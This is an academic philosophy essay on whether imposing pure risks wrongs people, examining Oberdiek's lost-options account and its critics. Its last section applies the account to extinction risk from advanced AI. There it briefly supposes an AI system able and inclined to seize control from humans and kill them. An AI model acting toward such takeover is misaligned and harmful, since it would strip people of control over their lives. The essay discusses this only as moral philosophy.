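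Maheshwari thinks that the account leaves out some of the things that can make an act wrong. A killer's intention may be one of them. In her example, Bill plays roulette with his sleeping friend Joe for fun. Playing does not make Bill more likely to intend to kill Joe. If he already intends to, his intention counts against the game directly, without any appeal to probability. The account would fit a man who tosses a coin to decide whether to form the intention, but such people are rare. She makes the same point about contractualism. If a principle that no one could reasonably reject forbids Bill's game, then the game itself breaks the principle, and it would be odd to say that the game is wrong only because it makes a later breach more likely.

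Parr and Slavny could probably accept this by amending their account. Facts that already hold when someone takes a risk would count directly against taking it, and those that don't yet hold would count according to how much more probable the risk makes them. This would make the account less tidy but keep its main idea.

Her other objection is more fundamental. To risk killing someone just *is* to make it more probable that one will kill them. So the account comes close to the claim that Bill's game is wrong because it is risky, when we wanted to know why riskiness should count against it. Maheshwari reports that Parr and Slavny admit relying on a basic moral fact that is "difficult to defend through independent argument". Defenders of the obvious answer will be content with that, but Griffin would not be, because the account assumes that a probability can matter morally once the harm has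 failed to occur.

### The Simple Account

Maheshwari's own proposal, the *Simple Account*, is that when it is wrong to risk doing something, that is because doing it is wrong. On this account, Bill acts wrongly because killing is wrong.

Thomson had seen a difficulty with this sort of explanation. If I play roulette with you and the gun does not fire, I have not harmed you, so my harming you cannot be why I acted wrongly. Maheshwari replies by distinguishing particular moral facts from general ones. A particular fact, such as that *this* killing was wrong, requires a killing, but the general fact that killing is wrong holds whether or not Bill ever kills anyone. She compares his game to a failed attempt at wrongdoing, which is still wrong because it could have become the wrong that was attempted. Bill need not be trying to kill Joe, but his game could also have become a killing.

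The Simple Account covers the intentions and principles that were a problem for the buck-passing account, because it is based on the wrongness of killing as a whole rather than the separate facts that make killing wrong. It also applies when Bill doesn't know his gun is a fake. That case is as awkward for Oberdiek as the case of Beth's blank cartridge.

The account's simplicity is also a weakness, because killing is just as wrong when the chance of it is one in a billion as when the chance is one in six. The general fact that killing is wrong therefore cannot by itself explain why one risk is worse than another or why some risks are permissible. The account starts from a risk that is already wrong and identifies what makes it wrong. Maheshwari says that more specific explanations can fill in the detail, and she counts the buck-passing explanation as one of them. But then much of the explanation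 depends on a probability again, and we still need to explain why that probability matters. "Killing is wrong" would also be a strange answer if Target asked what Shooter had done *to her*.

### What could easily have happened

Bowen (2022), in *Robust Rights and Harmless Wronging*, tries to say more about the victim. He works within the *interest theory* of rights. Raz gave the standard statement of it in the same book that Oberdiek draws on. On this theory, a person has a right against someone else only if, and because, her wellbeing is important enough to put the other person under a duty. The theory has trouble with cases in which someone seems to violate a right without doing harm, such as Roulette. In another such case, an airline attendant refuses to let a passenger board because he dislikes her, and the plane then crashes and kills everyone on it. The attendant has wronged the passenger,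 though she would be dead if he had behaved properly.

Bowen's solution is to look at what could easily have happened as well as what did. He borrows the philosopher Timothy Williamson's example of two balls at rest, one at the bottom of a hole and one balanced on the tip of a cone. Neither falls, but a slight breeze would have knocked the second one down, so it was never safe. When Shooter pulls the trigger, Target is like the ball on the cone. There could easily have been a bullet under the firing pin, and Target would then have been far worse off than if Shooter had left her alone. Under Bowen's *Safety Condition*, one person has a right that another act in a certain way only if the other's failure to do so makes her worse off in at least one comparison involving a nearby possible situation, and the difference is large enough to ground a duty.

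Oberdiek and Bowen both think that a person can have a complaint because of something that did not happen. Oberdiek considers what would have happened if that person had chosen differently, which is why his account suits traps. Bowen considers what would have happened if anything had been slightly different, including the position of a cylinder or a sponge. So his condition covers the sleeper, the baby and the surgical patient, none of whom could have avoided the danger by choosing differently.

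He admits that the condition "overgenerates" rights. Suppose a friend rings you as you are leaving the house, so you reach a busy road half a minute later than you otherwise would. You could easily have stepped out in front of a lorry. The call then seems to meet the condition, but you have no right that your friend not ring. Bowen can say that the condition is only necessary for a right, not sufficient, and that other conditions, about what the person knew or intended, for example, rule out the extra rights. Those conditions must then rule out many cases, and knowledge and intention are facts about the person who acts, not about the victim's wellbeing.

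The blank cartridge is a harder case for Bowen, who prefers to base rights on the facts rather than the evidence. If every cartridge in Beth's box was a blank and she had no other ammunition, it is not clear that Adam could easily have been shot. Adam might then have no right against her pulling the trigger, and Bowen would face much the same problem as an account of lost options based on objective risk.

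Bowen does not treat safety as part of wellbeing, since that would bring back the magnitude of harm problem. Stefánsson, replying to Rowe in 2024, does. On his view, a pure risk can be a harm because it sets back a person's interest in safety, even if she never learns of the risk. This defends Oberdiek's conclusion that pure risks can set back an interest, but it relies on an interest in safety, which a baby or a sleeper has as much as anyone, rather than on a claim about options. Stefánsson still has to deal with the magnitude problem and explain why safety matters when no harm follows.

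### One reason among several

Oberdiek could give up the claim that the moral significance of risking lies in lost options and say that they are one of several things that can make a risk wrong. Simons leaves room for this in Jotwell, since he objects mostly to the claim that the account identifies what is at stake in every case of pure risk. Maheshwari is more explicit in her 2024 paper. She thinks that isolationist and unificationist explanations are compatible, and that a complete theory of wrongful risking would often include both. If Bill leaves Joe with fewer safe options, that is one plausible reason he acts wrongly, and the wrongness of killing Joe is another. This is consistent with her rejection of the Constitutive Claim in her earlier paper, because an effect on someone's options might count against an act without being a harm.

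The more modest view can explain cases that the rival accounts handle badly. If Ana would never have gone near the lake, the trap did not raise the probability of her breaking her leg, and she could not easily have stepped in it. She therefore has little complaint under either the buck-passing account or Bowen's condition. Yet her neighbour still seems to have owed her some justification for deciding that she could not safely use her own path. The same is true of the reader in the chair who was never going to move. In these cases the person faces almost no danger, so the loss of options alone has to explain why a justification is owed.

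These are not typical cases of risk. The drunk driver, the careless surgeon and Shooter are all objectionable mainly because they could have killed someone. Lost options add to the case against the driver, but his drive would seem almost as wrong without them. Oberdiek asked why imposing a risk needs justification at all. On the modest view, the chance of harm would usually be reason enough, and the loss of options would be a further reason that sometimes applies. His conclusion would still hold, but his argument would no longer be the main support for it.

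The objection about babies would survive too, in a milder form. If a risk of death and a loss of options both count against Russian roulette, playing it with an adult is slightly worse than playing it with a baby, other things being equal. Some people may be able to accept this small difference, and it is easier to accept than the original result, on which the baby lost nothing that mattered.

We could test how much lost options matter by holding the chance of death fixed and varying only the options. Suppose the device under your chair will kill you if you move, and there is a 10% chance that you will. In another room, a machine has a 10% chance of shooting someone whatever she does. Both of you survive, and neither of you ever finds out about the danger. You had only one safe option, so on Oberdiek's view you may have the greater complaint. But she had no safe option at all. It is hard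 to be confident that either of you was more seriously wronged. Any difference is much smaller than the one a higher chance of death would make.

Even if the loss of safe options is only one of several reasons why risking is wrong, it would need some limit, because nearly everything people do makes something slightly less safe for somebody. Smith notes that treating pure risks as setbacks to autonomy could bring a right against risk under the broader right not to be harmed. But he thinks this would only restate the puzzles about which risks infringe such a right, without immediately solving them.

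## Whether everyday risks wrong everyone

Making toast carries a tiny chance of starting a fire that kills a neighbour. A driver puts everyone along the road at some risk, and an airliner does the same to everyone underneath it. If each of these acts makes something less safe for somebody, and doing so takes an option away, then Oberdiek's account seems to imply that most people wrong a great many others every day.

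Oberdiek can't reply that such risks are unusual, because he writes in the introduction to his book that risk "utterly permeates life" today, and he endorses the sociologists' description of ours as a "risk society".

### The paralysis problem

Anyone who believes in a right not to be put at risk faces this old difficulty, however they explain the right. If nearly every act puts somebody at risk, people could respect the right only by doing almost nothing. Philosophers call this the *paralysis problem*. Robert Nozick, who according to Stockholm University was the first to discuss the role of risk in theories of moral rights, had to explain in 1974 why people may run trains and mines but may not play Russian roulette on strangers.

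One response is that people have a right only against risks above a certain size. Smith objects with an example in which the threshold is one in 500,000. A man puts one bullet in one of 100,000 six-chambered revolvers, picks a revolver at random, spins the cylinder and fires at a sleeping woman. Her chance of dying is one in 600,000, so on this view he infringes no right of hers. Yet he seems to infringe her right as surely as Shooter infringes Target's.

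A threshold also gives people an incentive to spread risk across more people. In a case that Smith takes from the philosopher David McCarthy, a man wants to get rid of a toxic chemical. If he dumps it in a pond he shares with one neighbour, she has a one-in-a-thousand chance of harm. If he dumps it in a river, each of a million people downstream has a one-in-a-million chance. If the threshold lies between these two risks, he infringes his neighbour's right by using the pond but nobody's right by using the river. Yet if the risks are independent, dumping the chemical in the river has about a 63% chance of harming someone.

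McCarthy therefore drops the threshold. He holds that every risk, however small, infringes a right, but that people may infringe rights when they have good enough reasons. For example, if you will die without a drug that a stranger has in bulk, and there is no time to ask, you may take some even though it is hers. On this view, the man at the river infringes a million rights, which seems much closer to the truth. But the reasons for making toast are weak, so the neighbour's right must be even weaker if they are to outweigh it. Critics call this the "cheapening of rights". Smith doubts that wanting toast instead of bread is the kind of reason that could ever outweigh someone's right.

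You should presumably pay for the drug afterwards, so a defender of McCarthy's view can add that people owe compensation for the rights they infringe, even permissibly. If a death is worth ten million dollars, a one-in-a-billion chance of death is worth one cent. Someone who makes toast would owe each endangered neighbour about a cent per breakfast, and working out these debts would cost far more than the debts themselves. If people may impose risks only when they pay for them, and nobody can work out what they owe, they are paralysed again. If they instead pay only when a fire kills someone, an unharmed neighbour gets nothing for the infringement of her right.

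The idea is more promising as a proposal about law, since insurers and tax authorities can collect small sums from millions of people. *Is the Risk–Liability Theory Compatible with Negligence Law?* defends McCarthy's version against Perry and Arthur Ripstein, who had argued that similar ideas are incompatible with central features of negligence law. But a workable tax on risk would not show that a cook who doesn't pay it wrongs her neighbour.

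### A trap in a remote forest

Oberdiek could avoid the problem by denying that trivial risks take away any option that matters. He thinks, for example, that the trap in a remote forest does not reduce the autonomy of someone who lives and works in a city.

It is not obvious why the forest trap doesn't count as a loss for the city dweller. She could take a train to the forest and step in it, so it has made one spot unsafe for her, just as the neighbour's trap made the lake path unsafe for Ana. If the forest trap doesn't count because the city dweller will never go there, then Ana also loses nothing if she doesn't intend to go to the lake. A better explanation is that thousands of other spots offer the city dweller the same things as this one. Ana has only one path to the lake, so she loses a kind of walk that no other path offers.

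This explanation works for distant places, but most everyday risks are close to home. The faulty toaster next door makes it slightly less safe for a woman to be in her own house, which is one of her most valuable options. To set that risk aside, Oberdiek would have to say that a one-in-a-billion chance of death is small enough to leave the option perfectly acceptable. That is plausible, since people who know about such risks still stay at home. But it reintroduces the threshold and the case of the man with 100,000 revolvers. Sleeping in a house with a one-in-600,000 chance of being shot is also acceptable by ordinary standards, because people accept comparable dangers on long drives.

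Steigleder (2012), in *Risk and Rights*, describes another of Oberdiek's examples, from the 2009 paper. All the red cars of a certain model explode in use, while the blue ones do not. Nobody can buy and drive a red one without getting hurt, so that option is closed to every customer, including those who don't know about the defect. Most people would be just as happy with a blue one. If interchangeable options hardly count, a man who nearly bought a red car but chose blue at the last minute has lost about as much as the city dweller. But he would still have a serious complaint against the manufacturer.

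The philosopher Ben Colburn makes the more general point that taking an option away from someone may still leave her with an adequate range of options. If autonomy requires only an adequate range, most everyday risks don't reduce it at all, and the paralysis problem disappears. However, Oberdiek would then lose much of his explanation of serious risks, so he needs autonomy to come in degrees. But if it does, making someone's home very slightly less safe should also reduce her autonomy, and Oberdiek can't count the risk imposed by a drunk driver without also counting the risk imposed by a cook.

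Wall's standard might help Oberdiek distinguish risks that wrong people from risks that don't. In *Autonomy and Options*, Wall argues that we should judge a set of options by whether it is optimal for the person who has it, and a set can be optimal without including every square metre of a forest. He also denies that there is a plausible case for providing everyone with an optimal or even an adequate range, so a person whose options fall short of the best does not automatically have a claim against anybody. This makes it easier to explain why the cook owes her neighbour nothing, but an account based on lost options then needs a further reason why the drunk driver owes the woman on the pavement anything.

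Steigleder doubts that the loss of an option can support a right at all. In his example, workmen repairing a pipe under the pavement he uses every day leave holes that he has to walk around. He has fewer acceptable ways to walk, but this does not trouble him as long as he can see the holes, the workmen have fenced them off, and there is a safe way past. A hidden hole would take away the same piece of pavement. Oberdiek can reply that the repairs are justified, but if only the lost pavement mattered, the repairs would justify a hidden hole too. The workmen could not justify the danger that a hidden hole creates.

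### Rights as conclusions

Oberdiek's other defence is to admit that everyday risks close options but argue that people are often justified in closing them. For example, people usually have good reasons to cook.

McCarthy would agree, but he and Oberdiek describe the result differently because they disagree about what rights are. For McCarthy, the neighbour has a right against the risk of fire, but the cook's reasons outweigh it. Oberdiek treats rights as the conclusions of moral arguments, so he would compare the neighbour's interest in a safe home with the reasons for letting people cook before saying what she has a right to. She probably has a right against the cook going out and leaving a pan of hot oil on the stove, but she has no right against the cook making toast. Oberdiek therefore doesn't have to recognise trivial rights that trivial reasons can outweigh, which would make rights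 less important.

The drawback is that a right can no longer help settle what people may do. Smith relies on the idea that rights rule out certain justifications, such as that an act would be fun. If a right is only the result of weighing reasons, Oberdiek has to rule out those justifications during the weighing, and he can't appeal to the right to do it.

Oberdiek's view also makes it harder to explain why anyone should pay for the harm they cause by a justified risk. If you infringed the stranger's right by taking her drug, that explains why you owe her something. On Oberdiek's view you had no duty to leave the drug alone, so the debt needs some other basis. In Jotwell, Simons makes the related observation that Oberdiek seems to assume, without argument, that people are responsible only for their faults. Courts hold people strictly liable for abnormally dangerous activities and for defects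 in the products they manufacture, and many philosophers think that morality is sometimes strict too. A company that blasts rock as carefully as it can may still have to pay for its neighbours' broken windows, even if it did nothing wrong. Oberdiek's argument explains why a careful motorist owes nothing to the people she safely passes, but it leaves open what she owes if a tyre bursts and she hits one of them.

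Autonomy is also a reason to permit some risks. A ban on driving would protect pedestrians' options but take options away from everyone who wants to drive. Steigleder's theory accounts for this with two rights. Everyone has a right not to be exposed to risks of relevant harm without sufficient reason, and also a right, within limits, to do things that put others at risk. He then distinguishes two kinds of risk. Permitting the first kind in general would damage people's wellbeing, while prohibiting the second kind in general would damage their freedom. Playing Russian roulette on sleeping people belongs to the first kind, and making toast presumably belongs to the second.

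The point also fits Oberdiek's claim that someone who imposes a risk asserts authority over another person's life. People who live close together cannot each keep complete authority over their own safety. Your neighbour exercises a little authority over your safety whenever she cooks, and you do the same to her. You each cede some authority, without any explicit agreement, so that you can both get on with your lives. By this reasoning, a drunk driver takes much more authority over other people's safety than they have ceded to him.

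### The Amish farmer

To decide how many of other people's safe options someone may take away, Oberdiek asks the contractualist question of whether anyone could reasonably reject the principle that permits the activity. Simons explains that this involves an *intrapersonal* comparison, in which each person weighs her own benefits against her own burdens and nobody adds up benefits across people.

Suppose a factory's fumes give one neighbour a one-in-a-hundred chance of a fatal illness and save each of ten million customers a dollar. An economist might allow this, because at ten million dollars a life the risk costs 100,000 dollars, and the customers save ten million. The negligence test associated with the American judge Learned Hand is similar. It usually treats leaving out a precaution as negligent when the precaution would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. On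 Oberdiek's test, the neighbour can reject any principle that permits the fumes, because she may die of them, while no customer stands to lose more than a dollar.

Driving easily passes the test for most people because, although other people's cars put them at risk, they also drive, take buses, or eat food that came by lorry. The hard case is an Amish farmer, whose community rejects modern transportation. A lorry can kill him as easily as it can kill anyone else, but he wants nothing that it carries. If he could reject the principle that permits driving, he alone could stop everybody from doing it.

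Oberdiek answers that the principle should cover "any activity with the same risk profile", meaning anything comparable to driving in its dangers and benefits, rather than driving alone. The farmer does such things too. His horse might bolt on the road, and the fire he lights to clear a field might spread. Oberdiek writes that people like him still benefit "from imposing risk as such". The farmer therefore couldn't reasonably reject a principle that allows these activities, even if he has no use for some of them.

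Simons finds this promising but asks whether it implicitly brings back the adding-up that Oberdiek opposes. His worry seems reasonable, because the farmer would do just as well under a narrower principle that permitted horses and field fires but not lorries. If the farmer has to accept the broader principle, the reason seems to be that millions of other people want lorries.

Oberdiek could compare people one at a time instead of adding up their complaints. A woman who needs her car to get to work would lose a great deal under the narrower principle, while the farmer would be only slightly safer. If her complaint is stronger than his, it would justify the broader principle even if she were the only driver in the country. Smith mentions contractualist views that measure complaints in roughly this way, discounting a possible harm by its probability. This seems to be the better answer, but it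 makes the appeal to risk profiles unnecessary, because we could justify other people's driving to the farmer without finding anything dangerous that he does.

This reply is also in tension with Oberdiek's rule that people must give a risk its gravest description. The rule forbids the mine owner to use a wide description, but the reply to the farmer relies on a very wide one, which treats driving as one of many risky activities from which everyone gains something. Simons complains that Oberdiek largely neglects the fair distribution of risk, and the farmer's objection is about distribution, since he bears a share of the danger from cars but gets none of the benefits that the rest of the public gets.

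The same-risk-profile test works less well for the man with the revolvers. If he chooses from about 170 million revolvers, the chance that he will kill the sleeping woman falls to one in a billion. He gets some pleasure from the game, as the cook does from her toast. The two activities now seem to have the same risks and benefits, so a principle that permits one should permit the other. Oberdiek might refuse to count pleasure in endangering people as a benefit, but Smith imagines a player who takes no such pleasure. This player's toaster is broken, and someone has promised him a slice of toast if he plays. He wants the same thing as the cook, yet a bystander could still use force to stop him.

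Another way to help the farmer would be to give weight to how he feels about danger. A project at Stockholm University proposes that the stringency of a right against risk should depend on its holder's attitude to risk, because that attitude is evidence of how much he values what the right protects. A farmer who would not travel by car for any money would then have a more stringent right than a racing driver. This would treat him as an individual, but giving every nervous person a more stringent right is also likely to make paralysis worse.

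### Ten thousand drivers

Suppose Ana has to cross a road to reach the village, and each driver who passes while she crosses has a one-in-a-million chance of hitting her. No one would call the walk unacceptable because of the risk from one driver. But if she meets 10,000 such drivers over the years, her chance of being hit at least once is about 1%.

It is unclear whether this closes an option. If ten cars pass on each crossing, one walk carries a risk of one in 100,000, and she needs a thousand walks to reach 1%. Any particular walk is still fairly safe, but walking to the village every day for years has become less safe. Since Raz is concerned with how people shape a whole life, this might matter more to her autonomy than a single bad morning would.

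Risks can also accumulate at one time and place. Many streets where children once played now carry thousands of cars a day and are no longer safe to play in. Parents know this, so this is not a pure risk. But a child who kept playing there, unaware of the danger and lucky enough not to be hurt, would have lost the same safe option as the other children.

No single driver made the street too dangerous for the children to play in, because it would be just as unsafe if any one driver had stayed at home. If an option closes when danger reaches a fixed point, either no driver closed this one or the blame falls on whichever driver happened to push the danger past that point, which would be absurd. If options close by degrees, each driver removed perhaps a ten-thousandth of the children's option to play there. She needed a reason to do that, and getting to work is more than enough. Every driver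 can therefore justify her trip, even though the traffic as a whole leaves the children with nowhere to play.

The contractualist test works better if we apply it to a principle that lets everyone drive down the street. A child who objects to that principle can cite the combined danger from all the cars. This is not the kind of adding-up Oberdiek wanted to avoid, because all the small burdens fall on one person. If the child's complaint is strong enough, the principle has to change, perhaps to one that permits driving on main roads but not in front of houses.

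From that we can work out which rule people should have, but not who wronged the child while they had the wrong one. A driver who keeps to the speed limit on a badly planned street can hardly reroute the traffic, but the council could, and it may have failed in its duty. Steigleder distinguishes the question of which risks an individual may impose from the social question of which risks should be prevented, reduced or redistributed, and he holds that the state has obligations concerning cumulative risks. He thinks we probably can't answer the social question until we know what individuals may do. This case is a problem for Oberdiek because a council that does nothing has not imposed a risk on anybody. If the council wronged the child, it did so because it had a duty to protect her options, and an argument about *imposing* risk does not explain where such a duty comes from.

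### Accidents that need explaining

Smith tries to solve the paralysis problem by adding a second measure of risk. The usual measure depends on how probable the harm is. His measure, *normic risk*, depends on how abnormal the harm would be. An outcome is abnormal in his sense if it would need a special explanation beyond the act itself.

If a neighbour died because someone made toast, we would want an explanation. There might have been bad wiring or something flammable beside the toaster, and we would ask why nobody put the fire out or raised the alarm. If the sleeping woman died because a man fired a revolver at her head, her death would need no such explanation. The bullet had to be somewhere, and it was no stranger for it to be in front of the firing pin than anywhere else. Adding more revolvers makes her death less probable but no more abnormal, just as one set of winning lottery numbers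 needs no more explanation than another.

Smith ranks possible situations by how normal they are, with the most normal at zero. The abnormality of the harm is the difference in rank between the most normal situations in which someone performs the act and the most normal ones in which she performs it and it causes harm. This difference is zero for roulette, however many revolvers there are, and large for toast. Smith proposes that people have a right against acts for which the difference falls below some threshold, so the man with the revolvers infringes the woman's right, while the cook does not infringe anyone's.

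Smith tentatively bases this kind of right on responsibility. If a toaster starts a fatal fire, the death is partly due to things the cook did not know about and could not control, so she is not fully responsible for it. The man would be fully responsible for killing the woman, however unlikely he was to do so.

The proposal also changes the choice between the pond and the river. If it would be normal for the chemical to harm somebody downstream, it must be normal for it to harm some particular person, because anyone harmed would be a particular person. So nobody can reduce normic risk by spreading it across a crowd. If people use the water, and exposure at the high end of the ordinary range would make them ill, the man who uses the river infringes a million rights. But if there is a high fence along the bank and trespassers face prosecution, any injury would need explaining, and the river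 could be the better choice even if the chance that it harms someone is still 63%. Smith admits that some people will not accept this.

Smith does not use normalcy to defend Oberdiek's account, but Oberdiek could use it to say when a risk closes an option. An option would be closed if getting hurt were a normal result of taking it. The reliable trap would close the lake path to Ana, while the woman next door to the cook could still safely stay at home. This would give Oberdiek the limit he needs without a probability cut-off. But a trap that works one time in a million might close the path as completely as one that always works, since no special explanation would be needed if it worked. To explain why the trap that always works is worse, Oberdiek would have to bring probability back in, as Smith does when he says that roulette with more revolvers may be morally preferable.

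Some everyday risks also look more like roulette than like toast. When a man starts his car, the people nearby breathe varying amounts of exhaust, and some may be vulnerable enough to become ill. This resembles Smith's version of the unfenced river, where harm at the high end of ordinary exposure needs no special explanation. If exhaust works the same way, drivers infringe the rights of many people whenever they start their engines, and the paralysis problem returns for driving, one of the activities that first raised it.

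Normalcy does not help with accumulation either. If it would be abnormal for each of 10,000 careful drivers to hit Ana, it would be just as abnormal for at least one of them to hit her, by the same reasoning that applies to crowds. Even with a million drivers, and about a 63% chance of being hit, her normic risk would be no higher than the normic risk from the driver whose hitting her would need the least explanation. Smith allows that someone could accept a right against high probabilities as well as one against high normic risks. But each careful driver imposes a risk on Ana that is low by both measures, so even with both rights she would have no complaint against any of them.

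## Whether a global risk from AI narrows anyone's options

A careful driver exposes a few people to a very small risk, but if some of the researchers who build advanced AI are right, their employers are exposing everyone alive to a much larger one. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) illustrates the ethics of this with a taxi ride. You are in the back seat with your two closest relatives when a bridge ahead begins to lift for a ship. The driver asks whether he should try to jump the gap. Jumping would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car, so you would say no.

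Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who in August 2025 was about to decide whether to release a new model, GPT-5. Millions of people would find it useful, but there was also some chance that it would be able and inclined to take control of the world from humans, and perhaps to kill them all.

The cases differ in three ways. The taxi example uses a stipulated probability, but nobody has a reliable figure for the AI risk. The possible benefits and harms of AI are both much greater. And the driver asks his passengers first, while Altman has asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives he may be risking. Häggström thinks each difference gives Altman more reason for restraint than the driver has.

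### Consent and the veto

A surgeon needs a patient's informed consent before operating. Häggström draws on the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson to explain why it is difficult to require the same of anyone who risks people's lives with a new technology. If everyone has a veto, a single refusal can block any project that affects many people, and technological progress would halt. Without a veto, Hansson thinks it is inappropriate to speak of informed consent at all, because the procedure "leaves individuals without the right to opt out".

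Häggström settles for democratic consent. He wants elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed about it, and he wrote in 2025 that there was nothing of the kind. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a survey favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. This is evidence of how worried they are, but a survey of specialists does not provide the democratic consent Häggström wants.

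Even after a fair election, the losing side could not escape the risk from AI. Someone who dislikes living near a chemical plant can move to another town, at some cost, and an Amish farmer can at least keep away from main roads, but nobody can move away from a risk to the whole human species. This makes it natural to describe the risk in Oberdiek's terms, as taking away people's options without their permission.

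Neither Oberdiek nor his critics seem to have applied his account in print to AI, nuclear weapons or climate change. Perhaps the closest work on climate is a thesis by Westeren, which argues that people today can protect the autonomy of future people and work out what kinds of options those people will need. Applying the account to AI means reasoning from what Oberdiek says about traps and drunk drivers, and he might not accept the result.

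### The same danger on every path

The trap made the lake path worse than the village path, but a risk of extinction is the same on both. If an AI system kills everyone next spring, it will kill Ana whether she has gone to the lake, gone to the village or stayed at home. The patient with the forgotten sponge also faced the same risk whatever he chose to do, but only he was in danger.

Oberdiek's case can be read in two ways. On the first reading, an option closes only if choosing it adds to a person's danger. The AI risk then closes none of Ana's options, and on Oberdiek's account she has lost nothing. On the second, an option closes if she would be in danger while taking it, so the risk closes all of them. Since Oberdiek thinks that enough traps would leave a person with no autonomy, everyone's autonomy would already be gone. Yet people still choose careers, marry and move house, and these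 choices seem as much their own as before. By the same reasoning, nobody would have been autonomous since the superpowers built enough nuclear weapons to destroy each other.

As with Shooter's gun, the risk that an AI system will take control and leave people alive but with very few choices does not yet take away any of their options.

A defender of the account could say that the relevant options are long-term plans rather than morning walks, or that a life free of the risk is an option. They could also say that the risk closes off every option to a slight degree.

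### Plans that take thirty years

On Raz's view, as Rowe summarises it, people need enough options "from which to plot their own life". They plot their lives partly through plans that take years, such as training as a surgeon, raising a child or planting an orchard. A danger that continues from year to year affects these plans more than short ones.

Suppose each year brings a 1% chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone, whatever happened in earlier years. The chance that no catastrophe interrupts a plan lasting *n* years is then 0.99ⁿ, which is about 90% for a ten-year plan and about 74% for a thirty-year plan.

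Some people in the industry think the risk is about this large. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" within the next decade above 10%, according to a BBC report carried by Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026). A 10% chance spread evenly over ten years is just over 1% a year. Other estimates are far lower. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, cite a tournament in which forecasters gave roughly a 3% chance of human extinction from AI this century, or about 0.04% a year over 75 years.

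| Length of plan | Chance of no interruption at 1% a year | Chance of no interruption at 0.04% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 99% | 99.96% |
| 10 years | 90% | 99.6% |
| 30 years | 74% | 98.8% |

At the higher figure, the risk does worsen some options more than others. A woman who starts ten years of surgical training and dies in the ninth has spent those years preparing for work she never does. Her sister, who takes each year as it comes and dies on the same day, has spent them doing what she enjoyed. They were equally likely to die, but the surgeon's plan depended much more on surviving. So the risk changes her range of options as well as putting her in danger. The same is true of the patient with the sponge, but not of a sleeper whose danger is over in a second.

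Extinction would also ruin plans that can survive the planner's death. A man who plants walnut trees for his grandchildren may expect to die before the trees are fully grown. His plan can still succeed after he dies, but only if there are grandchildren to benefit from it.

The fact that the risk falls on everyone at once seems to matter to one person's options only in this way. A one-in-a-million chance that all eight billion people die together has the same expected number of deaths, 8,000, as eight billion independent one-in-a-million chances of death, one for each person. Häggström takes that figure very seriously but does not treat it as decisive. Each person's walks and careers are also equally dangerous in both cases. Many people would think it far worse to gamble with the whole species, but an account based on each person's safe options cannot explain why, except by appealing to plans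 that need survivors.

It is hard to argue that AI risk closes off long plans, because it doesn't make them *unsafe* in Oberdiek's sense. The trap would hurt Ana because she took the lake path, whereas training as a surgeon doesn't cause an AI catastrophe. The training is less likely to succeed, but it is no more dangerous than any other way of spending ten years. If a lower chance of success is enough to close an option, a recession also closes options when it makes a business more likely to fail. And a plan with a 74% chance of not being cut short is usually still worth starting. At a 10% yearly risk, ten years of training would have only about a 35% chance, and it would be more reasonable to call that option closed.

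### Living free of the risk

In his Jotwell review, Simons asks whether a driver endangered by someone weaving through traffic has really lost choices. He suggests that she may instead have lost some of her ability to live free of the risk of death or injury. Oberdiek could try to treat a life free of the risk as an option, since he counts ways of being as options and being free of a danger is a way of being. AI developers would then have closed that one option for everybody and left the others open.

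This avoids the dilemma, but too easily. Every risk, even the trap in the remote forest, closes the option of living without it, so saying that developers have taken away the option of living free of AI risk adds little to saying that they have imposed the risk. It is also odd to call living free of AI risk an option. Oberdiek quotes Raz's line that autonomy "is exercised through choice". Before anyone built advanced AI, Ana lived free of any danger from it, but she did not choose to and could not have chosen otherwise.

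Being able to get out is a better candidate for the option that the risk removes. The taxi passengers could say no, or ask the driver to stop so that they could walk. If he had simply accelerated, he would have taken this option from them even if the car had landed safely. It is an ordinary option, which they could have used or not.

But the AI case is different, because the passengers had an exit before the driver sped up. When a company creates a danger to everybody, it does not take away an exit, because people previously had nothing to escape from. They do lack a say in whether the danger exists, and Oberdiek can object to that as the company asserting authority over their lives. But then it would make little difference how many safe options Ana has.

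### Every option slightly less safe

If a risk can partly close an option, an extinction risk need not destroy anyone's autonomy. A 1% annual risk makes a year by the lake and a year in the village each about 1% less safe than they would otherwise have been, so people lose a little autonomy. At 50% a year, they would have very little control over their lives, however many careers they could choose from.

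Oberdiek's text supports this reading better than the other two. He names the forest trap and a range of only one option as the extremes, then writes that "the action lies in between these poles", which fits a loss that can be larger or smaller. But he is discussing how many options a person has left, and applying this to how safe each option is takes a further step. Raz's interest in whole lives indirectly supports the appeal to long plans. Treating a life free of risk as an option has less support, because in Oberdiek's argument safety is a condition that options have to meet.

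But the matter-of-degree reading creates a problem that did not arise with the trap. Ana's loss of options could differ from her chance of injury in that case, but the two always match when the danger is the same whatever she does. Each of her options is 1% less safe this year, and her chance of dying in a catastrophe this year is also 1%. The account then gives the same answer as the obvious explanation, that developers need a justification because they might kill her, and it is hard to see why that explanation needs to mention her options.

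*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a legal paper on the international obligation to regulate AI, starts more directly, from the right to life, because other rights, such as privacy and free expression, depend on it. One could say the same about options, since a dead person has none. Oberdiek could reply that a right to life does not explain what is wrong with a danger that never kills anyone, which was his original question. That is fair, but if nobody dies, what is wrong with making everything Ana might do 1% less safe needs explaining as much as what is wrong with exposing her to a 1% chance of death.

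A catastrophe short of extinction would suit Oberdiek's account better. In an essay quoted by The Free Press Journal's *Biological risks may soon follow*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned that "biological risks may soon follow" the risks AI already poses to cybersecurity. Suppose someone used AI to design a dangerous virus. Nurses would be more likely to catch it than shepherds, so the risk of an outbreak makes nursing less safe in much the way the trap made the lake path less safe. A nurse could complain of losing a safe option even if no outbreak came. Extinction is harder for the account because it would kill the shepherd too.

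### A risk nobody can measure

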